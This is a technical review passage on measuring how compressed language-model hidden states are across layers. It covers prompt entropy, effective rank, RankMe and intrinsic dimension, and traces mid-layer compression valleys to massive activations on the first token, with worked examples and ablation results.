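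Keeping only the uncertain positions reduced the variance of the entropy curves across prompts by 36 to 48 percent. But the last layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an entropy of only 0.044. With natural logarithms, that is an effective rank of about 1.04 out of a possible 32. A shared offset or an oversized token could produce a value this low, and the score can't distinguish the two because the formula doesn't include centring.

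### Normalising each token

Once all the token vectors have the same length, only their directions affect the score. Some researchers scale each vector to a root mean square (RMS) of 1 instead of a length of 1, which gives the same result.

This step is part of the original definition of matrix-based entropy. *Optimal Randomized Approximations for Matrix-based Rényi's Entropy* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2022) gives that definition, which divides each entry of the Gram matrix by the lengths of the two vectors involved. With the dot product as the kernel, each entry becomes a cosine similarity. Skean and colleagues instead divide the whole matrix by the sum of its diagonal, which gives tokens with longer vectors more weight. Two researchers could therefore both compute matrix-based entropy with a linear kernel and report effective ranks of 3.63 and 2.28 for the same four tokens.

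The table below adds results for normalised tokens to Wang's measurements of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B from the previous section. The measurements use the pooled tokens of the 256 passages, and the ceiling is 1,024.

| Layer | Tokens | Effective rank of the covariance matrix | RankMe | Largest direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | raw | 1.06 | 120.13 | 99.5% |
| 14 of 28 | normalised | 308.96 | 718.24 | 5.8% |
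| Last | raw | 192.90 | 770.63 | 13.4% |
| Last | normalised | 192.19 | 765.11 | 13.1% |

At layer 14, normalisation raises the effective rank almost 300-fold and RankMe sixfold. Wang attributes the raw values to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the hidden states of a few tokens. The audit has no run with the first position deleted, so it is unclear how much of the increase that deletion alone would have produced.

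Normalisation also reverses the order of the two layers by effective rank, while RankMe is lower at layer 14 with or without normalisation. Whether the middle of this model appears more compressed than its end therefore depends on both the formula and how the rows are treated. Wang tested only two layers of one small model, so other models may behave differently.

The last layer hardly changes because Wang took its hidden states after the model's final normalisation step, which already gives the tokens similar lengths. The transformers library, a common tool for extracting hidden states, returns only the last layer's states in this form. A curve of raw scores across depth can therefore jump at the last layer. Taking the last layer's hidden states before the final normalisation step, or normalising the tokens at every layer, avoids this.

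There are reasonable arguments for and against normalising the token vectors before computing the score. In most current language models, each layer normalises its input before using it, so the tokens' directions are closer to what the next layer uses than their raw lengths are. But the residual stream carries the unnormalised vectors, and their lengths determine how much a later update can change them. It makes sense to report the scores with and without normalisation when they differ a lot.

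The order of normalising and centring matters. Wang normalised first. Centring first would give every token's deviation from the average the same weight, even deviations close to zero. Wang also left the variance of each coordinate unchanged. Scaling the coordinates to equal variance would remove some of the unevenness the score is meant to measure.

### Computing the spectrum

Skean and colleagues point out that the N × N Gram matrix Z Zᵀ and the D × D matrix Zᵀ Z have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can use whichever is smaller. For a 20-token prompt, the smaller one is the Gram matrix, with 400 entries. For Wang's 31,000 pooled tokens, the Gram matrix would take up 7.7 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, while Zᵀ Z takes up about 8 megabytes. One can also build Zᵀ Z batch by batch without storing all the hidden states.

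Both matrices contain products of hidden states, which makes rounding errors a bigger problem. A singular value that is 100,000 times smaller than the largest becomes an eigenvalue that is 10 billion times smaller. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so rounding errors can be larger than an eigenvalue of that size. These errors hardly affect the eigenvalue effective rank, but they can affect RankMe, which can depend on thousands of weak directions. Wang ran the model in a 16-bit format and accumulated the sums in 64 bits. That avoids further rounding errors but can't undo those already in the hidden states. An alternative is to compute the singular values directly from Z.

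The full calculation for one layer is usually fast enough. It becomes slow with a Gaussian kernel and many data points, because the Gram matrix then has no smaller counterpart. Dong and colleagues developed an approximation for such cases. It estimates the sum of the eigenvalues' powers by multiplying the matrix by random vectors, without finding the eigenvalues. In a test with 5,000 artificial data points, it estimated the order-2 entropy to within 0.1 percent in 1.2 seconds, while finding all the eigenvalues took 27 seconds.

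That comparison overstates the method's usefulness at order 2, where squaring and adding the entries of the matrix gives the exact answer with even less work. The approximation is more helpful at other orders, such as 1.5 or 3, but it becomes less accurate near order 1, the most common choice for language models. Near order 1, the formula's denominator is close to zero, which magnifies any error. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of random vectors needed grows without limit as the order approaches 1.

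### The ceiling and the length of the prompt

If the hidden states have at least N coordinates, a prompt of N tokens has an effective rank of at most N and an entropy of at most log N. In natural logarithms, this maximum entropy is 3.0 for 20 tokens and 6.2 for 500. Researchers usually divide the entropy by its maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

When the normalised entropy is 0.5, the tokens occupy √N directions, not half of the available ones. That is 4 of 16 directions for a short prompt and 16 of 256 for a longer one. Readers can recover the effective rank only if they know N and the divisor. Skean and colleagues' 2024 paper reports normalised entropies but does not state the divisor.

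Dividing by the ceiling also does not make the score independent of length. Skean and colleagues report that their normalised entropy increases with the length of a random prompt, although they call it "theoretically invariant to length".

This result comes from experiments in which researchers gave Pythia-410M extreme inputs. In the first, they took 1,000 WikiText prompts and gave each token a probability p of being replaced by one fixed token from the same prompt. (An appendix describes drawing a random token from the prompt instead, but its examples repeat a single word.) As p rose, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that the model detects repetition and discards redundant information.

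Some of this drop would occur without any processing by the model. Replacing half of 100 perpendicular token vectors of equal length with copies of one vector lowers the effective rank from 100 to about 14, because half of the rows become identical. Showing that the middle layers compress repetition therefore requires comparing their drop with the drop in the input vectors.

In the second experiment, Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary. Entropy rose, mostly in the first few layers, and they inferred that early layers are more sensitive to noise. Repetition may again explain part of the effect, because ordinary text often repeats words like "the", while tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary seldom repeat.

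The third experiment used random prompts of increasing length. Raw entropy rose with length and normalised entropy rose more slowly, which the paper took to mean that each further token adds less unique information. But the logarithm alone would make the increases shrink. If every token were perpendicular to all the others, the eleventh would add 0.095 to the entropy and the hundred-and-first only 0.010, although each adds one new direction. Normalised entropy can't exceed 1, so its growth has to level off too.

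The simplest precaution when comparing layers is to use the same prompts throughout. When comparing texts, one can cut all prompts to the same number of tokens. Two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so it is best to report the ceilings on their scores as well.

### Too few rows and noisy rows

The score is too low when the rows are a small sample from a larger population, such as 100 prompts used to represent all the texts a model might read. A score meant to describe only a single prompt doesn't have this error, because that prompt's tokens are the whole population.

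The participation ratio shows why this happens. Its denominator contains the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows, including each row paired with itself. A row always matches itself perfectly, however many directions the population occupies. With N rows, these self-pairs make up 1/N of all pairs, so they inflate the average most when N is small. For centred rows of equal length, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

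1 / measured value ≈ 1 / number of rows + 1 / number of columns + 1 / true value.

The column term is there because neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons. It drops out for a language model, where every coordinate of the hidden state is available. If the true participation ratio is 200, then 50 rows give an estimate of about 40, 200 rows give 100, and 2,000 rows give 182. A reliable estimate therefore needs many times more rows than there are directions to count.

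Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the pairs that match a row with itself. Without centring, the corrected value is the average of KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ divided by the average of Kᵢⱼ², where Kᵢⱼ are the entries of the Gram matrix and both averages are over pairs of different rows. For the four-token example, this gives 23.5/6 = 3.92, compared with 1.77 from the ordinary formula. Four rows are far too few to trust either number, but the example shows how large the correction can be. The centred version, for which Chun and colleagues have published code, has more terms and needs at least four rows.

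In tests on artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the method recovered that value across a wide range of sample sizes. The Llama 3 test used 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was much too low at every layer, but its curve across depth kept roughly the same shape. A small sample may therefore be enough to show where a curve rises or falls, if every layer uses the same texts, but it is not enough to report the number of dimensions.

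This correction applies only to the participation ratio. The eigenvalue effective rank is also biased downward, because entropy is concave. For normalised, uncentred rows, the average entropy over many small samples therefore can't exceed the entropy of the whole population. If the score drops noticeably when recomputed on a random half of the rows, the sample is too small.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the score. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for rows that are averages over several contexts, such as a word's average hidden state across different sentences. With few contexts, each average contains random error that spreads about equally over all directions. If the true averages vary in only 10 of 1,024 directions, with equal variance in each, and noise adds 1 percent of that per-direction variance to every direction, the participation ratio rises from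 10 to about 40.

The noise also differs between models, which makes comparisons unreliable. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the variance of a token's hidden state across contexts differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. The proposed remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, average each half separately, and use the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, while the real differences between words appear in both. Chun and colleagues use the same idea to remove noise from repeated brain recordings.

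### What a paper needs to report

Readers can compare a layer score with other published scores only if the paper reports the following:

- The model, the layer, and the point within the layer where the researchers took the hidden states. For the last layer, this includes whether they took them before or after the final normalisation.
- The texts, any filtering, and the number and length of the prompts.
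- What each row stands for, and the number of rows and columns.
- What happened to the BOS token and the padding.
- Whether the researchers centred the matrix or normalised the tokens, and in which order.
- The kernel, the formula and its order α, and whether the shares come from singular values or their squares.
- The base of the logarithm, the ceiling, and any divisor.
- The numerical precision, particularly for RankMe.
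- The largest direction's share of the spread, which shows whether one direction determines the score.
- How the researchers averaged over prompts. If two prompts have effective ranks of 2 and 50, the average rank is 26, but the exponential of their average entropy is 10.
- The variation between prompts, and the score on a random half of the rows if they are a sample.

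## How the scores change from the first layer to the last

In an autoregressive transformer such as Pythia-410M, prompt entropy usually starts high, falls within the first few layers, stays low for much of the network and rises again towards the end. The curve differs for other architectures and other ways of building the representation matrix. Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, peaks at a depth where prompt entropy is low.

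### The drop in Pythia and similar models

Skean and colleagues described this compression valley in Pythia-410M, using prompts from WikiText. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. The researchers applied the order-1 eigenvalue formula to unscaled, uncentred hidden states and averaged the results over 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They found very similar curves for 5,000 examples each of computer code, web prose and competition mathematics. They also saw the drop in three much larger models, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, but tested these on only one prompt.

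The drop begins at a fixed layer in each model, whatever the text. In Pythia-410M, it begins at layer 5 of 24. Across models, the scores stay low from roughly 20 to 85 percent of the depth, and in Llama 3 8B the low stretch starts almost immediately, so "middle layers" can mean most of the network. The scores fall abruptly but recover more gradually. In Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B, the largest direction steadily becomes less dominant, especially over the second half of the layers.

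The depth of the valley is harder to tell because the paper calls its entropy normalised but gives the values in bits. For a 200-token prompt, a normalised entropy of 0.5 means about 14 effective directions, while an entropy of 0.5 bits means only 1.4. The difference matters less at the bottom of the curve, where Llama 3 8B falls to about 0.02. That means 1.11 effective directions if the value is normalised and 1.01 if it is in bits.

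Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found a deeper drop in the larger ones. They interpret this as a greater ability to distil relevant features. But larger models can also start higher. Each hidden state in the 14-million-parameter model has only 128 numbers, so a prompt's tokens can occupy at most 128 directions, however long the prompt is. A wider model can start above that limit and fall further, even if both models reach the same minimum. The finding is also difficult to check, because the caption of the plot cited for it describes a different comparison, between Pythia, Mamba and BERT.

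### Mamba, BERT and image models

Mamba is a state-space model that predicts each token from the ones before it, as Pythia does, but carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. On the same WikiText prompts, Skean and colleagues found a flatter entropy curve in Mamba-370M than in Pythia-410M. Their 2024 study likewise found no compression in Mamba2-8B comparable to that in Llama 3 8B. Two captions in the 2025 paper, each covering several metrics, are inconsistent about Mamba. One groups it with Pythia as changing a lot in the middle layers, and the other describes it as more stable. The main text describes Mamba's curves as flatter and more uniform.

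BERT-base learns by filling in missing words and can use the words on both sides of each token. Its prompt entropy stayed high in every layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model with access to the whole text at once has less need to discard information. Normalisation could also explain the result. BERT normalises its hidden states after every update, which keeps the token vectors at similar lengths, while Pythia adds its updates to a residual stream that it never normalises in place. Equalising these lengths can raise the score sharply, so BERT's design might flatten its curve whether its attention runs in one direction or both.

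To see whether the drop is specific to language, Skean and colleagues examined five image models, which process patches of a picture much as language models process tokens. In AIM, which predicts each patch from the earlier ones, entropy dipped in the intermediate layers. For the other four models, ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, they report that classification accuracy and robustness to altered inputs rose steadily, but they don't describe how entropy changed. The contrast between AIM and the others is therefore clearer for accuracy than for compression.

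They conclude that autoregressive training causes the valley, in images as well as in text. However, AIM is only one image model, and Mamba is also trained autoregressively, yet its curve is nearly flat. The results better support the narrower claim that the valley appears in autoregressive transformers. The comparisons do not show which features of those models are necessary for it.

### Where in a layer the drop appears

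A transformer layer changes the residual stream in two steps. It first normalises the hidden states, passes them through attention and adds the output to the residual stream. It then does the same with an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each of these operations and found a marked drop only after the additions. The normalised inputs and the outputs of attention and the MLP often showed only mild compression.

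They concluded that the residual connections, which add each update to the residual stream, cause the valley in entropy and may act as a noise filter. But the output of attention is only one such update, and its entropy can differ from the stream's for many reasons. The normalised input is a better comparison because it contains the same hidden states as the residual stream, rescaled to similar lengths. If entropy is much higher after this rescaling, the tokens still point in many directions and the valley mostly reflects their unequal lengths.

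This interpretation is tentative because the normalisation step usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can shrink a dominant coordinate. It is also unclear which formula Skean and colleagues used, because the plot's caption refers to effective rank and the text to entropy.

### Training and fine-tuning

Skean and colleagues followed Pythia-410M from the first of its 143,000 training steps to the last, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that Pythia's developers had published. Prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The researchers connect the early layers' stability to the detokenization hypothesis, which holds that these layers mainly convert raw tokens into a basic representation and then have little more to learn.

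*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the valley emerges around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, in Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The researchers used a single maths problem. They took no measurements between steps 1 and 1,000, so the valley may have appeared earlier. The result is compatible with the steady fall that Skean and colleagues observed if the valley forms early and then deepens.

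Random text produces a different pattern. Skean and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia's checkpoints prompts of 512 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Entropy was the same at every layer when training began, and later in training it fell increasingly towards the last layers instead of the middle. The finding that the drop starts at a fixed layer comes from meaningful text and may not hold for random tokens.

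Fine-tuning can raise or lower the entropy curve. LLM2Vec adapts language models to produce embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts, by letting each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones and then training the model further. In the 2025 paper, a version of Llama 3 8B with two phases of unsupervised training had higher prompt entropy than the original, while a version with an additional supervised phase had lower entropy. Both versions use attention in both directions, so that alone can't explain why BERT's entropy is high. Both also represented altered copies of a prompt more consistently than the original did, so this kind of robustness can improve whether entropy rises or falls.

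In the same paper, Skean and colleagues compare Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained further on mathematics and on chain-of-thought answers, where the model writes out its reasoning step by step. The maths model's prompt entropy was higher and varied less between examples. They take this as evidence that chain-of-thought training preserves more context throughout the layers. But they plotted entropy against text length, not depth, so the comparison doesn't show how the layers differ. It also can't separate the effects of chain-of-thought training and the additional mathematics.

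### Prompts that fall into two groups

An average curve can also hide a split between prompts. In 2024, Skean and colleagues found that medical prompts fell into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group in the middle layers of transformers, but not in state-space models. They found the layers where the split was strongest with the dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak.

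They ruled out prompt length and overlap with the training data as causes, and they read prompts from both groups and found no difference in difficulty or terminology. The cause remains unknown. They don't describe checking the lengths of the token vectors. A prompt with one unusually long token vector could have a very different entropy from a prompt with several or none, so comparing the lengths in the two groups would be an obvious next step.

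### Newer models

Goel and colleagues found what they call an "activation wave" in two more recent models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose 36 layers they number from 0 to 35, entropy is high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at layer 28, where it reaches 0.469. It then falls to 0.044 at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, climbs to 0.718 at layer 26 and is still 0.530 at the last layer.

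Each layer's matrix consists of 32 averaged rows, so these values are not ordinary prompt entropies. Goel and colleagues found the same wave shape without the filter that keeps only uncertain positions, so the filter does not explain the wave, but the averaging might.

With natural logarithms, the effective rank peaks at 1.6 for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama, out of a possible 32. Even at the peak, therefore, one or two directions account for most of the spread in each matrix.

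The last part of the Qwen curve does not fit the idea that middle layers compress most. Goel and colleagues searched for the three layers whose combined hidden states had the lowest entropy and found layers 0, 1 and 35. They concatenated the layers' vectors, which gives more weight to layers whose vectors have larger norms. Norms usually grow with depth, so the low score probably comes mostly from layer 35.

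They also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same rows relative to one another. In the Llama model, CKA was similar across all layers except the first and last, although entropy rose over much of that range. In the Qwen model, CKA changed more often with depth. Entropy can therefore change considerably between two layers that arrange the rows similarly.

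### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Studies have found that intrinsic dimension peaks where prompt entropy dips. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) measured intrinsic dimension to understand why the middle layers of language models best predict brain activity. They took 10,000 random 20-word passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and kept only the hidden state of each passage's last token at each layer.

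In the three Pythia and three OPT models tested, intrinsic dimension peaked between the first and last layers. The position of the peak varied from layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160M to layer 9 of 12 in OPT-125M. Earlier studies that found a central peak include one by Valeriani and colleagues from 2023 and one by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues from 2025, which associated the peak with a phase of abstract language processing.

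Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Reaching twice as many neighbours therefore requires going 2^(1/d) times as far, which is 2 times on a line, 1.41 times on a plane and 1.07 times in ten dimensions. GRIDE compares the distances from each passage to its 128th and 256th nearest neighbours in Pythia-410M, then finds the value of d that best fits all of these ratios.

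If the neighbours are too close, the estimate mostly reflects noise, and if they are too far away, the curvature of the surface distorts it. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a range in which the estimate was stable. Halving or doubling the number of neighbours moved the peak by at most four layers.

The conflict is clearest in Pythia-410M because researchers have measured both quantities in it. Its intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 12. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, nearly all the spread within a prompt lies along a single direction from about layer 5 to layer 15. Both patterns also develop during training. In Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension generally grew across the layers after step 1,000 and developed a peak at layer 13, while the entropy valley persisted.

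### How both can be true

Prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension weight directions differently. One direction with very large variance can keep entropy low, but GRIDE, the intrinsic dimension estimator, depends only on the ratios of distances between nearby points. Suppose a cloud of points has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of twenty others. Its participation ratio is 1.4 and its eigenvalue effective rank is 2.6. Locating a point in the cloud still takes 21 coordinates, and a neighbour-based estimate would approach 21 with enough points.

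The studies also built their matrices from different rows. Prompt entropy uses the vectors of all the tokens in one prompt, usually including a first token whose vector is unusually large. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, so their matrix left out the first token's vector. At the same layer, the token vectors within each prompt can have an effective rank close to 1 while the last-token vectors of different prompts vary in dozens of directions.

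Researchers have tested only part of this explanation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that preventing the first token from becoming oversized removed the entropy valley in Llama 3 8B. This supports the claim that the valley depends on one token that the intrinsic-dimension studies leave out, but it does not show what produces the peak.

Chun and colleagues found a peak with the participation ratio, also on last tokens, so a peak can appear without a neighbour-based measure. The choice of rows may therefore matter more than the choice of measure. Cheng and colleagues also tried linear measures of dimension, which predicted brain activity less well than neighbour-based ones, but that result does not show whether the two kinds of measure peak at the same layers.

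Skean and colleagues found that LiDAR was lowest in Pythia's middle layers, even though it compares different prompts rather than tokens. Each of its rows is the average of all the tokens in a prompt, including any oversized first token, so comparing prompts may not be enough to remove this dip.

A direct test would compute both entropy and intrinsic dimension in one model, on the tokens within each prompt and on the last tokens of many prompts. Repeating the within-prompt measurements without the first token would show how much of the difference is due to that token. None of these studies made the full comparison.

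### How far "intermediate layers compress most" holds

The table compares results for different rows and measures. Wang's figures are for layer 14 and the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B.

| Source | Model and text | Rows | Measure | Result for the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M, WikiText | Tokens of one prompt | Order-1 entropy | Marked drop |
| Wang | Qwen3-0.6B, instructions and answers | Pooled tokens, unscaled | Effective rank of the covariance matrix | 1.06, against 193 at the end |
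| Wang | Same | Pooled tokens, normalised | Effective rank of the covariance matrix | 309, against 192 at the end |
| Wang | Same | Pooled tokens, normalised | RankMe | 718, against 765 at the end |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, conversations | 32 averaged rows | Order-1 entropy | Low, but the last layer is also very low |
| Chun and colleagues | Llama 3, sentences in nine languages | Last token of each sentence | Participation ratio | Peak |
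| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia and OPT, the Pile | Last token of each passage | Intrinsic dimension | Peak |

There is good evidence that intermediate layers compress most in autoregressive transformers when compression is measured by the order-1 entropy of unscaled tokens within a prompt, including the first token. Mamba and BERT have flatter curves, so the pattern is not general to language models. It also doesn't mean that the middle layers represent different texts in fewer dimensions, because both studies in the table that used last tokens found a peak in those layers.

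The length of the token vectors is the most important qualification, as Wang's figures in the table show. Those figures cover only two layers, so the curve for normalised tokens could still dip at another layer. Plotting the scores for unscaled and normalised tokens at every layer would show whether the tokens point in fewer directions in the middle of a model or only differ more in length.

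## What causes the drop in the middle layers

Researchers have offered two explanations for the drop in prompt entropy. One is that learning to predict the next token leads a model's middle layers to discard details they don't need. The other is that a single token vector, usually the BOS token's, becomes so long in the early layers that its direction holds almost all of the spread. The second explanation has much stronger evidence, and it means that a layer can have very low prompt entropy without having discarded anything.

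### Discarding irrelevant information

Skean and colleagues gave the first explanation in their 2025 paper, arguing that an autoregressive model filters out non-local details in its middle layers and later expands the features it needs for its prediction. They call this an information bottleneck, a stage that keeps what matters for a task and drops the rest.

Their main evidence is the previous section's comparison between models, in which Pythia and the autoregressive image model AIM show the drop most clearly. As further evidence, they report that the drop grows during training, appears in the residual stream, and gets larger when a prompt repeats a token.

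These results show when entropy falls, but not what information the middle layers lose. One could test this directly by checking whether a probe can read some detail of the text from the early layers but not from the middle ones. The explanation also doesn't account for Mamba's nearly flat curve. Skean and colleagues leave the causes of the compression to future research.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

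*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, which shares two authors with Skean and colleagues' paper, instead traces the drop to massive activations. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states, which make those vectors very long. The paper argues that massive activations also cause attention sinks.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it has little to do with the text. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to one. Many heads put most of this weight on the BOS token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* measures this with a sink rate, the fraction of a layer's heads in which the BOS token receives an average weight of at least 0.3.

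Attention sinks may be useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to contribute. The BOS token's value vector is close to zero in these heads, so attending to it leaves the other tokens almost unchanged.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps, usually MLPs, create them. This happens in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and in the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The large values then persist in the residual stream because the following layers' updates to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few steps cancel the large values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

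The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input together. For a few output coordinates, the result grows with the square of how closely the input matches one direction, and the weights make that growth very steep. Few tokens match the direction closely enough to produce a large output.

The first token reliably develops massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Its attention step therefore applies the same linear transformation in every prompt, which moves the token's representation towards the direction that triggers them. Sun and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in the first position, and 31,887 developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

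Massive activations can occur in a model without a BOS token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found them in Qwen3-4B, which has no such token, on whatever token came first. They arose in the seventh layer, and the first token's hidden state then had almost the same direction and length through the middle layers, whatever the input.

### The theorem and its corollary

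*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one sufficiently long vector forces the entropy to be low. The proof uses three quantities:

- M is the squared length of the BOS vector.
- R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other token vectors. M + R is therefore the sum of all the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.
- a is the fraction of R that lies along the BOS vector's direction. If θᵢ is the angle between token i and the BOS token, a = Σ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ / R, where the sum leaves out the BOS token. It is 0 if every other token is perpendicular to the BOS token and 1 if they all lie on the same line. (The paper writes it as α, but it is unrelated to the order of a Rényi entropy.)

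The theorem gives a minimum for the largest eigenvalue, which is the square of the largest singular value σ₁:

σ₁² ≥ M + aR

For any direction, we can add up the squared lengths of the token vectors' projections onto it, and σ₁² is the largest such sum. Along the BOS vector's direction, the BOS token contributes M and the other tokens together contribute aR, so σ₁² is at least M + aR.

The corollary turns this into bounds on the scores in terms of the ratio c = M/R, which compares the BOS token with all the other tokens combined.

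First, dividing both sides of the theorem by M + R gives a minimum for the largest direction's share of the spread, p₁:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + a) / (c + 1)

Second, the eigenvalues sum to M + R and the largest is at least M + aR, so the rest sum to at most (1 − a)R. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least (c + a) / (1 − a) times the sum of the rest.

Third, the entropy has an upper limit. For a given largest share, entropy is highest when the other directions divide the rest equally. For a matrix of rank r, this gives

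S(1) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

As c grows, p approaches 1 and the limit approaches 0. The same happens if a approaches 1, since the tokens then all lie on one line.

The proof of the third result assumes that −p₁ log p₁ is at most −p log p, which can fail when p is below about 0.37. The result still holds whenever p is at least 1/r, because the result's right-hand side then falls as p rises. A massive activation easily satisfies that condition, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect the paper's argument.

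The theorem covers only the case of one oversized token. According to the paper, with n such tokens most of the spread would lie in at most n directions, so the entropy would still be low. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the number of directions is often close to one in practice. In Llama 2 7B, the oversized tokens of a prompt point in nearly identical directions once the massive activations have formed.

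### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 99 mutually perpendicular tokens of length 1, and a BOS token of length 100 that is perpendicular to all of them. One eigenvalue is 10,000 and the other 99 are 1, so M = 10,000, R = 99 and a = 0. The ratio c is 101, and the largest direction's share is 0.990. The entropy is 0.100 with natural logarithms. This equals the corollary's limit because the remaining directions have equal shares. Dividing by log 100 gives a normalised entropy of 0.022, close to the 0.02 that the paper reports for Llama 3 8B.

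The table compares this prompt with three variations.

| Tokens in the prompt | Eigenvalue effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 99 perpendicular tokens of length 1, no BOS token | 99 | 99 |
| The same tokens with a BOS token of length 100 | 1.11 | 19.7 |
| BOS token of length 100, with the other 99 tokens all identical | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| BOS token of length 100, with 99 perpendicular tokens of length 10 | 19.7 | 88.2 |

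Adding the BOS token lowers the effective rank from 99 to 1.11, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged. A probe on any of those vectors would work equally well either way.

The third row is more worrying for anyone interpreting a low score. The 99 other tokens have merged into a single vector, still perpendicular to the BOS token, which erases the differences between them. Yet the effective rank only falls from 1.11 to 1.06, because the score barely depends on the other tokens once one token dominates. RankMe differs clearly between the two cases, though the BOS token lowers it a lot too.

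The effective rank can recover without any token changing direction. In the last row, the ordinary tokens have grown tenfold while the BOS token has stayed the same size, and the effective rank is 19.7.

Prompt length also matters, because c compares the BOS token with all the others combined. With 999 perpendicular tokens of length 1 instead of 99, the largest direction's share would fall to 0.91 and the effective rank would rise to 2.5.

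### Evidence from trained models

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tested six models on 7,500 GSM8K problems, and all six behaved as the theorem predicts. In each one, the BOS token's vector became much longer than the others, entropy dropped and the sink rate rose, all at about the same depth. In Gemma 7B, all the token vectors start out long, and the early layers shorten the ordinary ones instead of lengthening the BOS token's. The theorem still applies because it depends only on the ratio of the lengths.

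Changes in the BOS token's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Their average correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Llama 3 8B was an extreme outlier. Its BOS token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so the changes from layer to layer are close to zero and their correlation means little. According to the paper, this model weakened the average correlation and increased its variation. The model is still among the clearest examples of the effect, since its entropy is very low wherever the BOS vector is very long.

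The correlation of −0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model has only a few dozen layers and a single layer where both quantities jump can produce a correlation close to −1. The two quantities also come from the same matrix, so the theorem guarantees some of the correlation.

Comparing the corollary's upper limit with Pythia-410M's actual entropy is a better test, because it shows whether the BOS token accounts for the size of the drop. On 100 passages of general text, the limit was far above the measured value in the early layers, but the two were almost identical from about layer 5 to layer 15. In those layers, the largest eigenvalue was also nearly equal to the BOS token's squared length. Setting a to zero made little difference, so alignment between the BOS token and the others contributes little to the drop. In these layers, one can calculate the entropy almost exactly without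 knowing anything about the other tokens except their total squared length.

A similar pattern appears in a model trained on DNA. Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, measured the layers of Evo-1-8k-base to choose one for predicting whether bacteria resist antibiotics. Effective rank rose until layers 9 and 10 and fell at layer 11. At the same layer, a few tokens came to account for most of the total vector length, and the largest values occurred increasingly often at the first token. Tai did not test whether one change caused the other.

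### Removing the massive activation

The most direct evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a trained model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* sets the MLP's update to the BOS token to zero in the layers where massive activations form, and leaves attention and the updates to all other tokens in place.

In Llama 3 8B, disabling this one update in the first layer prevented the drop in entropy, which stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The BOS token's vector was never more than twice as long as those of the other tokens, and the sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1, fell to zero. Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in stages. Removing one stage reduced the drop in entropy, and removing all of them, across two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia-410M, eliminated it.

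The researchers also limited the size of the massive activation in Pythia-410M without removing it. According to the paper's text, entropy rose and sinks weakened as the limit became stricter. The plot's caption contradicts this by linking smaller massive activations to more compression, but the theorem and the other ablations support the text.

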